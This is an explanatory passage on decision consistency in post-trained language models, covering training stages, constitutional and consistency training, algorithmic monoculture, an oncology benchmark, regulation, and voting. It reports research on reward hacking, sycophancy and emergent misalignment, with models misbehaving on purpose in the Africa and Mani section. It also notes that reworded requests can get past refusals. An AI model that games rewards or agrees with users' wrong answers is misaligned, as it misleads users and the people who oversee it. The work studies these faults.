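Most of the loss of diversity on the Think route came from imitating other models, before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to narrow training data, which came from only two models. The Instruct model regained some diversity when it learned from more varied examples, then lost it again in DPO. The effect of a training method therefore depends on the data and on the earlier training stages. Human feedback can't be the main reason these models lost diversity, since much of the loss happened during imitation.

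Some of the narrowing made answers more reliable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, post-training mostly taught Olmo to repeat solutions it could already find. Every Olmo model solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, but on a single attempt the base model solved 56% and the final Think model solved 93%.

On other tasks, training also narrowed the range of correct answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the correct outputs, 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following formatting instructions. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the loss there came from removing wrong programs.

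Similarly worded answers can still contain different decisions. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the Think model's answers became 78% less diverse in meaning, but a separate classifier found more contradictions than agreements between them. The researchers can't tell whether the model was changing its position or was just incoherent. The Instruct model's answers contradicted each other less. A measure of text diversity therefore can't replace a count of flips, although the two probably fall together on many tasks.

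Writing out reasoning before answering did not account for the loss of diversity. When the researchers made the Think models skip this step, accuracy fell on many tasks but diversity did not recover. Turning off a model's reasoning may therefore make its answers worse without making them more varied.

### Steadier wrong answers

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of these studies to measuring repeat consistency. It compared two small Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the reward depended only on the final answer. Each model answered every question 256 times. The researchers grouped responses with the same final answer and calculated the entropy of the groups, so differences in wording did not count.

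Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model had never or almost never answered correctly. On those questions, the lower entropy mostly meant that the trained models repeated wrong answers more often. An operator who treated agreement between runs as a sign of correctness would have become more confident in those wrong answers.

During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the software makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, the question has no effect on that update. If the model answers a question correctly in 4 of 256 attempts, a group of eight answers will contain no correct one about 88% of the time. Most updates therefore come from easier questions, and these updates can make correct answers to hard questions even rarer.

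Training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the test from about 61% to 74%, but the share of questions it solved at least once stayed at 97%. Of the questions it had answered correctly in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts before training, it answered 83% correctly more than 128 times afterwards. Of those it had answered correctly only one to four times, about 17% had no correct answers after training. In this case, training mostly made the model more consistently right on easier questions, and sometimes made it more consistently wrong on hard ones.

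These before-and-after comparisons hold model size and access fixed, so they isolate the effect of training much better than comparing Claude with Llama does. They are consistent with the IBM finding that instruction-trained models were steadier than their base versions. But Kim and colleagues tested models with at most 3 billion parameters on mathematics, and their results may not apply to a flagship commercial model used to decide an insurance claim.

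### What constitutional training changes

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced constitutional training, Anthropic's method for training a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The researchers wrote about ten principles in plain language and had a language model apply them, whereas standard RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human judgements.

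The method has two stages:

1. In the supervised stage, a model that has learned only to be helpful answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies. The software asks it to criticise its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle, then to rewrite it. After several rounds, the researchers train a model to imitate the final versions.
2. In the reinforcement learning stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful request. An AI chooses the one that better fits a principle. The researchers combine these choices with human judgements of helpfulness, train a preference model on both, and use its scores as the reward.

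In one example from the supervised stage, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then criticises its own answer on the grounds that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and it writes a revised answer advising against the hacking.

Bai and colleagues write that the reinforcement learning stage "mimics RLHF", except that an AI supplies the preferences about harm. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the method as a structured form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The formula for the optimal policy still applies, so written principles can change the reward of each answer but not how that reward changes the model's probabilities.

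An AI judge that applies one clear principle might label similar cases more uniformly than a large group of people would, which would make the reward differences larger and the decisions steadier. But if two principles favour different answers, the judge's labels could split much as human raters' labels do.

The original aim of constitutional training could even make decisions less steady. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions because human raters had rewarded evasive replies. A model that refuses every such question is perfectly steady. Bai and colleagues wanted their model to engage with the request and explain its objections, which leaves more room for its answers to vary.

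"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested models with 52 billion parameters, some trained with human feedback and others with constitutional training. People compared the models' answers, and at a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful. The comparison measured which answers people preferred, not how often each model repeated its own decisions. Sending the same borderline requests many times to a model of each kind would have compared their consistency with size, developer and serving held fixed.

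### Replications on open-weight models

Anyone can apply constitutional training to an open-weight model. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3 8B, using DPO in the final step. The success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers fell by 40.8%, and helpfulness scores fell by 9.8%.

The final model also showed clear signs of model collapse, a deterioration that can occur when a model learns from its own output. Zhang suggests that small models may not write well enough to improve themselves this way. The same written principles could therefore affect an 8-billion-parameter model and a flagship model quite differently. A collapsed model might also score well on repeat consistency by repeating the same faulty text, so a replication would need to check the answers' quality as well as their agreement.

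*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested the self-criticism step on several small open-weight models. Self-criticism reduced harm most in the models based on Llama, especially a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama. The other models could recognise harmful content in a standard test but were worse at criticising their own answers. The study calls the Llama version's harm reduction more "consistent", but this refers to results across prompts, not repeated runs.

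Papers that contrast "RLHF" models with "constitutional" ones often compare different companies' models rather than isolating the training method. For example, Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, labels Claude Opus 4.5 as trained by Constitutional AI and compares it with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered 100 school mathematics problems, and Mehta took the most common answer from 1, 5 or 20 samples. Going from one sample to five raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78% to 90% but lowered Claude's from 78% to 74.3%.

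These results provide almost no evidence about the effects of constitutional training, because the models also differ in developer, size, data and every other stage of training. The fall in Claude's accuracy was well within the range of chance. DeepSeek was right on 98% of problems with one sample, so its results had little room to vary.

One of Mehta's results also suggests a problem with the data. Claude's answer with reasoning differed from its answer without reasoning 27% of the time with one sample and 89% of the time with five. Every sample used the same prompt and temperature, so taking more samples should hardly have changed the rate.

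### When written principles conflict

Written principles leave many cases undecided. For example, the principle of respecting a user's choices may conflict with the principle of preventing harm. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains in its review of earlier research that human raters and training algorithms then have considerable discretion over which principle takes priority.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined such conflicts using 300,000 scenarios in which a model must favour one value over another. The researchers generated the scenarios from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They scored how strongly each model's answer favoured each value and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores across models.

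At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of the scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. Scenarios with high disagreement often pointed to contradictions or gaps in OpenAI's published specification for its models. The researchers argue that unclear rules lead to inconsistent feedback in training, which leaves models freer to choose between values.

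This explanation fits the optimal-policy formula. If a specification doesn't settle a case, both options may have similar average rewards, and each model may keep the preference it had before preference training. Different starting models would then lead to different decisions.

But disagreement between models doesn't show how often each model flips its own decision when a scenario is repeated. The models might each be steady but favour different values, or they might all flip constantly. Running each scenario many times on each model would distinguish these possibilities. If the scenarios with the most disagreement also produced the most flips, that would be good evidence that unclear principles make decisions less steady.

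### Open-weight models go through post-training too

The main objection to explaining the stability gap by post-training is that nearly all open-weight chat models are post-trained too. The developers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models all use methods that generate several answers and train on the better ones. Olmo 3 Think was trained with imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning, and lost 62% of its base model's diversity. If losing diversity were enough to make a model as steady as a commercial flagship, many open-weight models should have caught up.

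One reply is that commercial developers do more post-training. The reinforcement learning stage for Olmo 3 Think used about 105,000 prompts, while Shen and colleagues at ByteDance began with a million. But adding prompts doesn't always help. When Shen and colleagues added another five million, the model's test scores did not improve. They peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

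The quality of the feedback is a more plausible difference. For about 90% of the new ByteDance prompts, the reward model scored the answers above the reference answer. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the reference and had scored highly by exploiting patterns the reward model rewarded. They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts and began training with programming and mathematics tasks, whose answers software can check. Together, these changes produced better results than training on the original prompts.

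Depending on its quality, a reward model could make a model repeat right answers or wrong ones more consistently. However, the ByteDance study measured quality, not how often decisions flipped, and did not compare commercial with open-weight models. It shows that two models that have both been through "RLHF" can differ greatly in the quality of their post-training, but not that such differences cause the stability gap. Developers of commercial flagships rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to check whether they do.

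### Training for consistency directly

Developers can also use consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar outputs across repeated samples, different wordings or different answer formats. This avoids the cost of labeling right answers because the model's own outputs serve as training data.

Training a model on its own majority verdicts can reinforce bad behaviour if that behaviour is already the most common. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with a user in 60% of runs. If each training label is the majority verdict of three runs, about 65% of the labels will agree with the user. A model that learns from these labels will make the mistake more often, and repeating the process will increase the rate further.

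Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods at AISI. They first trained open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied these methods and measured how the rate of misbehaviour changed.

Five of the methods generate new training answers, for example by having the model choose the most confident of three answers or revise a draft. The other two use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong guess. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to answer the misleading prompt as it answered the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activations on the misleading prompt to match those on the plain one.

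| Behaviour | Runs in which it became rarer, methods combined | Average change with BCT | Average change with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad examples) | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlations (relying on irrelevant cues) | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
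| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, a user might claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6, and ask whether that is right. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that stays the same when the prompt changes, so consistency training preserves it. Reward hacking took many forms, so there was no single habit to reinforce.

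A control experiment supports part of this explanation. When the researchers trained models on their own most likely answers, without selection or revision, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average, but sycophancy hardly changed. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when models instead trained on the answers they chose as their most confident, and by 7.8 points when they trained on drafts they had revised. Training a model on its own output may therefore be enough to weaken a fragile habit, while the selection or revision step strengthens a stable one.

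The effect of consistency training also depended on the model's earlier training. It raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models but had almost no effect in the instruction-trained versions. Africa and Mani attribute this difference to RLHF, although the instruction-trained models had also had other post-training. In earlier research, the two paired-prompt methods reinforced the good behaviour of ordinary models, which mostly answered plain prompts well.

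The researchers had trained their models to misbehave on purpose, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a commercial product. They also measured how often each bad behaviour occurred, not how much more often the models repeated their decisions. As a side effect, consistency training raised the models' scores on a separate test of harmful requests in 489 of 494 runs. Scores rose from close to zero, meaning that the models hardly ever helped, to an average of 0.113.

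## What does the gap mean for trust in deployed decision systems?

A steady model treats identical cases alike, which is a good reason to prefer it when its decisions affect people. But it also repeats its mistakes, so a low flip rate alone doesn't make it trustworthy. Operators can reduce flips in both commercial and open-weight models by taking votes and passing split decisions to a person. With open weights, they can also keep the exact model they tested, which customers of a hosted service usually can't.

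### Identical cases, different outcomes

Suppose two people send a lender identical applications, and its model approves one and denies the other. Any reason the lender gives for the denial would apply equally to the approved applicant. If two runs agree on 98% of applications, about 2,000 of every 100,000 applicants would get a different decision from a second run. Few of them would find out, because each applicant sees the result of only one run.

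Human decisions vary too. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company where two underwriters who priced the same case typically differed by 55%, while the company's executives had expected about 10%. The book separates differences between people from "occasion noise", which is variation in one person's judgement of the same case at different times and is equivalent to a flip in a language model.

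An insurer that replaces 50 underwriters with one model removes the differences between underwriters, but the model will still sometimes change its decision when given the same case again. Even a model that does this fairly often could be more consistent than the department it replaces. To find out, the insurer would have to give the same cases to several underwriters and run the model on each case several times.

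Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrariness is a moral problem only in special circumstances. For example, a firm with two equally good candidates for one job could fairly toss a coin, but a benefits office has a duty to apply its rules consistently. When a model reaches two different decisions on the same case, the inconsistency is most serious if the rules settle the case, because one of the decisions must then be wrong.

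Errors matter more when an agent changes real records, because many agents can't reliably repeat their successes. If an agent pays refunds to 1,000 customers and gets 97% of them right, 30 customers receive the wrong amount or nothing. Rerunning the whole job could repeat payments that already went through.

### One model at many institutions

Suppose five lenders use the same model, and it wrongly denies 10% of qualified applicants. If it is perfectly consistent, it denies the same people every time, so one in ten qualified applicants can't get a loan from any of the five. If each qualified applicant instead has an independent 10% chance of denial at each lender, each lender still makes about as many mistakes, but only about one in 100,000 qualified applicants is denied by all five.

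When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, they can all reject the same people. Creel and Hellman are more concerned about this systematic exclusion than about a single arbitrary decision, and they suggest adding randomness to break the pattern.

Monoculture can also harm the institutions themselves. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a mathematical model of firms competing for candidates to show that the firms together can make worse hires when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any one firm's own evaluators. Separate evaluators make different mistakes, so one firm may recognize a good candidate whom another overlooks.

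Random second chances also help people who should be refused. If a model has a 10% chance of approving each fraudulent claim, someone who files five has a 41% chance of getting at least one approved. Users can get past some safety refusals the same way, by asking again. Repeating a refused request doesn't work on a perfectly steady model, but once a fraudster finds a claim that the model approves, the same claim will work every time.

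Institutions could get the benefits of both consistency and variety if each used a model that decides consistently, but different institutions used different models. Each lender would then treat identical applicants alike, and a lender could approve an applicant whom another had wrongly denied, but only if their models make different mistakes.

### Nine models on cancer treatment

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much nine models' mistakes overlap in cancer care, and how often the models act unsafely. They used 2,005 treatment decisions, 1,586 of them from US clinical guidelines. An item might describe a patient whose colorectal cancer has spread but whose tumour has not been tested for certain mutations. The model should ask for the test before recommending a drug whose effect depends on the result.

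The researchers counted two kinds of error as "hard failures". In one, the model acted although the guideline required it to stop and get more information. In the other, it chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible.

| Model | Weights | Guideline items correct | Hard failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 15.8% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 30.2% | 20.6% |
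| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 23.0% | About 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 37.2% | Between 4.2% and 7.7% |
| GLM-5.1, GLM-5, Qwen 3.6-Plus, MiniMax M2.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 27.7% to 32.5% | Between 4.2% and 7.7% |

All five open-weight models had low hard-failure rates, but so did two of the four closed models. The results therefore separate two decisive models from seven cautious ones, although Zhang and colleagues present low rates as typical of the open-weight group. One of the five open models may be misclassified, since APIFlow-Bench counts Alibaba's "plus" models as closed, but moving it would not change the pattern.

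The researchers attribute the high rates to training that rewards decisiveness, but they didn't compare versions of one model with and without that training. The two decisive models committed to an action on 27% and 33% of items, compared with 5% to 9% for the others. Their higher rate of unsafe commitments may therefore be roughly proportional to their higher rate of commitments overall.

The benchmark also favours caution, because about 84% of the guideline items required the model to ask for more information. A model that always asked would have no hard failures, but it would be little help to a doctor who needed a recommendation. Even so, neither decisive model was more accurate overall than the best cautious ones.

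A model with a low hard-failure rate can still be dangerous in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy on the guideline items, but in 6.0% of a separate set of colorectal cancer cases, it recommended a drug that the reference answer ruled out. That was the highest rate among the nine models.

The study didn't measure how consistently the models repeat a decision. The researchers requested temperature zero from every model, although the GPT-5 family doesn't support it. Perfect consistency would not have made a model's unsafe decisions safer, because every patient with the same record would have received the same unsafe decision. For a hospital choosing between these models, a difference of at least 13 percentage points in hard failures would probably matter more than a difference of a few points in flip rate.

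All nine models failed to fully solve the same 35.7% of the guideline items. When two oncologists checked 80 unsolved items, nearly all from the guidelines, both judged the reference answer wrong for only two. Across all 2,005 items, the best single model was right on 34.2%. Even if someone could always recognise the right answer when a model gave it, combining three models would raise this only to 50.7%, and combining all nine to 57.9%.

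The figures for the whole set make the models look worse than they are. The set's 419 colorectal cancer cases came from published reports, which favour unusual treatments, and the reference answer was whatever the patient's doctors had done, so a model that recommended the standard treatment could score badly. Two models can also give different wrong answers to the same item. Still, the guideline results suggest that a second opinion from a different model will often fall short on the same cases as the first.

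### Keeping the model that passed the test

An organisation that downloads open weights can keep running the same model for as long as it likes. The seller of a hosted model can change or withdraw it, and the software around the model can also change without notice, as may have happened when GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem shifted within nine days.

In the oncology benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) acted without necessary information on 56 guideline items, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) did so on 158. Premature treatment choices rose from 48 to 173, and requests for further evidence fell from 155 to 4. A hospital that moved to the newer model without testing it could have had about three times as many hard failures, even if each version repeated its own decisions consistently.

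Stored weights also make later audits possible. Suppose a woman complains that a lender's model denied her a loan a year ago because of her sex. The lender's records contain the model's input and decision, but an investigator would also want to change the applicant's sex and run the application again. If the model's decision can change between identical runs, the investigator would need to run each version many times to separate the effect of sex from chance. This is possible if the lender kept the weights, but not if it used a hosted model that the seller has since withdrawn.

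Khatchadourian and Franco make a similar argument for banks, which may have to reproduce a decision months or years later. They preferred open models for their tests because they could inspect how the software handled random seeds and sampling. They also logged each prompt and output, the settings, the software versions and the version of the documents the model had consulted. Without the original documents, even an unchanged model would receive different input.

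They also cite Anthropic's September 2025 report that a faulty build of its sampling software had caused random anomalies in Claude's output at certain batch sizes. A customer might have noticed strange answers but could not have inspected the software that produced them.

Controlling a model's weights does not guarantee consistent or correct decisions. *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* describes local deployment as a way to get fully controlled, replicable conditions, but its local models were the least consistent. An organisation that rents open weights from a hosting company gives up much of this control. Exact repetition also requires fixed sampling settings and a batch-invariant server. A frozen model keeps its faults and can become outdated, for example when doctors revise a cancer guideline.

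The choice between an open-weight model that the deployer controls and a hosted model that is more consistent in tests depends partly on how long decisions have to stay comparable. Suppose a hosted model gives different decisions in 1% of repeated pairs, and an open-weight model does so in 4%. From day to day, the hosted model treats identical applicants more consistently. But if the seller replaces it with a version that decides 10% of cases differently, identical applicants before and after the change are more likely to get different decisions than they would from the open-weight model.

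Measured steadiness should probably matter more than control for app recommendations, which users rarely revisit. For decisions that people can appeal years later, control should probably matter more, especially since an operator has other ways to reduce flips.

### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act comes close to requiring consistency. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or decide university admissions.

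Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act doesn't define "consistent" performance or specify how to measure it. They suggest it could mean that a measure such as accuracy should vary little over time. They add that some variation is unavoidable and that the acceptable amount depends on the context.

On that reading, a system could comply with Article 15 and still often change its decision on the same case. If a model is right on 90% of applications every month, its accuracy doesn't vary, even if it would deny a different 10% of the qualified applicants each time. Article 15 also requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but it doesn't require them to state how consistently the system repeats a decision.

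Another paragraph of the article may be more relevant to flips. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. A regulator could plausibly count a flip as an inconsistency. The article also allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which might include running the model several times and acting on the majority decision.

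Nolte and colleagues explain that these duties apply to the whole AI system, not just the model inside it. A company that builds a credit-scoring system must therefore meet them whether it uses a commercial model or an open-weight one. If it uses a hosted model, it depends on the seller to keep the model's performance stable.

These rules do not apply yet, because the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates will fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

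Technical standards could settle what "consistently" means, because a system that meets an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

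US bank regulators ask for less. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and it leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the OCC (2026), one of the issuing agencies, calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

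Khatchadourian and Franco classed GPT-OSS-120B as non-compliant based on broader principles, such as the international Financial Stability Board's call for consistent and traceable decisions. The new US guidance gives no basis for such a strict test, though banks that use language models must still follow other banking and lending laws.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to asking for a test of repeat consistency. In its draft guidance on AI in medical devices, the agency calls for evidence that a device performs predictably and reliably. The draft refers to repeatability and reproducibility studies as a way to quantify uncertainty in a device's output, according to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick.

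A repeatability study of a language model would send it the same case several times. The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* contains nonbinding recommendations. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the agency has also asked for ideas on how to detect changes in a device's performance over time.

### How many repeats are enough?

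An operator can estimate a flip rate by drawing cases from its real work and running each one twice. If two runs disagree on a share f of cases, the chance of finding no disagreement in n independent cases is

(1 − f)^n

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives approximately 3/n, so an operator who sees no flips in n cases can be about 95% confident that the flip rate is below 3/n. With 100 cases the limit is 3%, and with 300 it is 1%. A lender that wanted to rule out a flip rate above one in 1,000 would need about 3,000 cases without a flip.

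The same bound applies to repeated runs of one case, but then it limits only how often the model decides that case differently. The exact limit is slightly below 3/n for small samples, so if ten runs all deny a loan, the model could still approve it up to 26% of the time. Even 300 matching runs on an easy application would not show how consistently the model decides a borderline one.

If some decisions flip, the operator needs a confidence interval for the flip rate. Five flips in 500 cases give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.3%.

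Comparing two models takes more data than many published studies have. An operator would need to run about 1,100 cases twice on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flip rates of 2% and 4%. Fifty cases might be enough to identify a very unsteady model, but usually not to tell two fairly steady ones apart.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble normal use. The operator should therefore turn off caching where it can, spread the tests over several days and repeat them after each update. The tests should cover the whole system, including any search tools.

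### Voting and human review

A simple way to reduce flips is to run each case several times and take the majority decision. If single runs choose A 80% of the time, a majority vote of five independent runs chooses A 94% of the time. Two such votes agree 89% of the time, compared with 68% for two single runs. The table shows how the benefit depends on the original split.

| Single runs that choose A | Two single runs agree | Vote of five chooses A | Two votes of five agree | Votes with at least one dissent |
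|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 68% | 57% | 91% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% | 89% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% | 98% | 41% |
| 99% | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 5% |

Voting helps least in the most unstable cases. When a model's decisions split 60–40, two separate majority votes of five runs each still disagree 43% of the time. At 50–50, voting doesn't reduce disagreement.

Five runs normally cost about five times as much as one, but the software can stop as soon as three runs agree. Stopping then gives the same result as all five runs and takes 3.6 runs on average at an 80–20 split.

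The cost also depends on the model. One pass through the oncology benchmark cost $3.73 with the open-weight GLM-5.1 and $20.68 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so five runs with GLM-5.1 would have cost slightly less than one with Claude. Nobody has tested whether voting across five runs would have made GLM-5.1 more consistent than Claude, and it might not have closed the gap in accuracy.

Voting can make a model's answers worse. If a model choosing between two options is right in only 40% of single runs, a majority vote of five runs is right 32% of the time. Repeated votes agree with each other slightly more often than single runs do, but more of them are wrong. When a model makes the same mistake in every run, voting adds cost without changing the answer.

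An agent must not carry out its actions five times to vote on them. The operator could have it make five plans without access to the real records, then carry out the plan that most runs agree on. This works for a choice such as whether to issue a refund. It is harder for long tasks, where all five plans may differ and each step depends on the result of the previous one.

Another option is to send split votes to a person. Suppose a lender runs the model five times on each of 10,000 applications. On 9,000 of them, the model gives the same decision 99% of the time, and on the other 1,000 it does so only 70% of the time. If any disagreement among the five runs triggers a review, people would review about 1,270 applications, including about 830 of the 1,000 unstable ones. If only 3–2 votes trigger a review, the number falls to about 450, but the model decides more than half of the unstable cases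 alone.

Human review replaces some of the model's inconsistency with the reviewers' own. Two loan officers may disagree about a borderline application, as the underwriters in *Noise* did about prices. A reviewer who sees a 4–1 vote may also follow the majority. The operator could hide the vote until the reviewer has made a decision, and give some cases to two reviewers to see how often they agree.

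Split votes can't reveal errors that a model repeats every time. An operator could catch some of those by also checking a random sample of unanimous decisions, or by comparing the decisions of models from different developers. The shared failures in the oncology benchmark suggest that comparing models would still miss many errors.

Zhang and colleagues propose training a separate program to predict which cases are beyond a model's ability and pass them to a doctor. They did not build such a program, so its value is unknown.

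### Structured prompts

A more structured prompt can make a model's explanations more alike without making its decisions more consistent. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) asked models to sort the information in a case into facts, "heuristics" (inferences and assumptions) and "emotion" (signals about values or priorities) before choosing an action. In a loan application, for example, the applicant's income would be a fact, the assumption that it will continue a heuristic, and the urgency of the request would count as emotion.

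Lee and Park tested 26 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on Korean-language descriptions of decisions that students face. With the structured prompt, repeated answers became more similar in meaning for 17 of 19 older models and all 12 models in a newer group. Some models were in both groups. After comparing the prompt with other structured prompts, they attribute about 45% of the improvement to the structure and 55% to the three categories.

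The chosen actions did not become more consistent. Lee and Park measured them with

action consistency = 1 − H / log₂(number of possible actions)

where H is the entropy of the choices in bits. The score is 1 if every run chooses the same action and 0 if the runs are spread evenly over all of them. It was 0.69 with the ordinary prompt and 0.65 with the structured one. An operator who compared only the wording of the answers would have seen an improvement that the people affected by the decisions would not have noticed.

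When the newer models' structured answers were carried forward into the next turn, the share of decisions that changed between turns fell from 38.5% to 6.9%. But the structured answer normally includes the chosen action, so a model could keep its decision by copying that action. Carrying answers forward could help an assistant stay consistent within a long conversation, but it would not help two applicants with identical cases get the same decision, because the second applicant's conversation would start without the first one's record.

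Lee and Park don't claim that their prompt improves decisions. They disclose that one of them has applied for patents on parts of the method. Their study is weak evidence about the stability gap, because all the models in it came from four companies that mainly sell access to closed models.

One of the study's findings could still be useful to an operator. When the models received the same sorted information, they chose the same action almost every time, which suggests that much of the variation arises when a model interprets the case. A lender could have the model extract the facts once, ask the applicant to correct them, and base every later run on the corrected version. This would add a step for each applicant, and the decision would be only as reliable as the facts the applicant approved.
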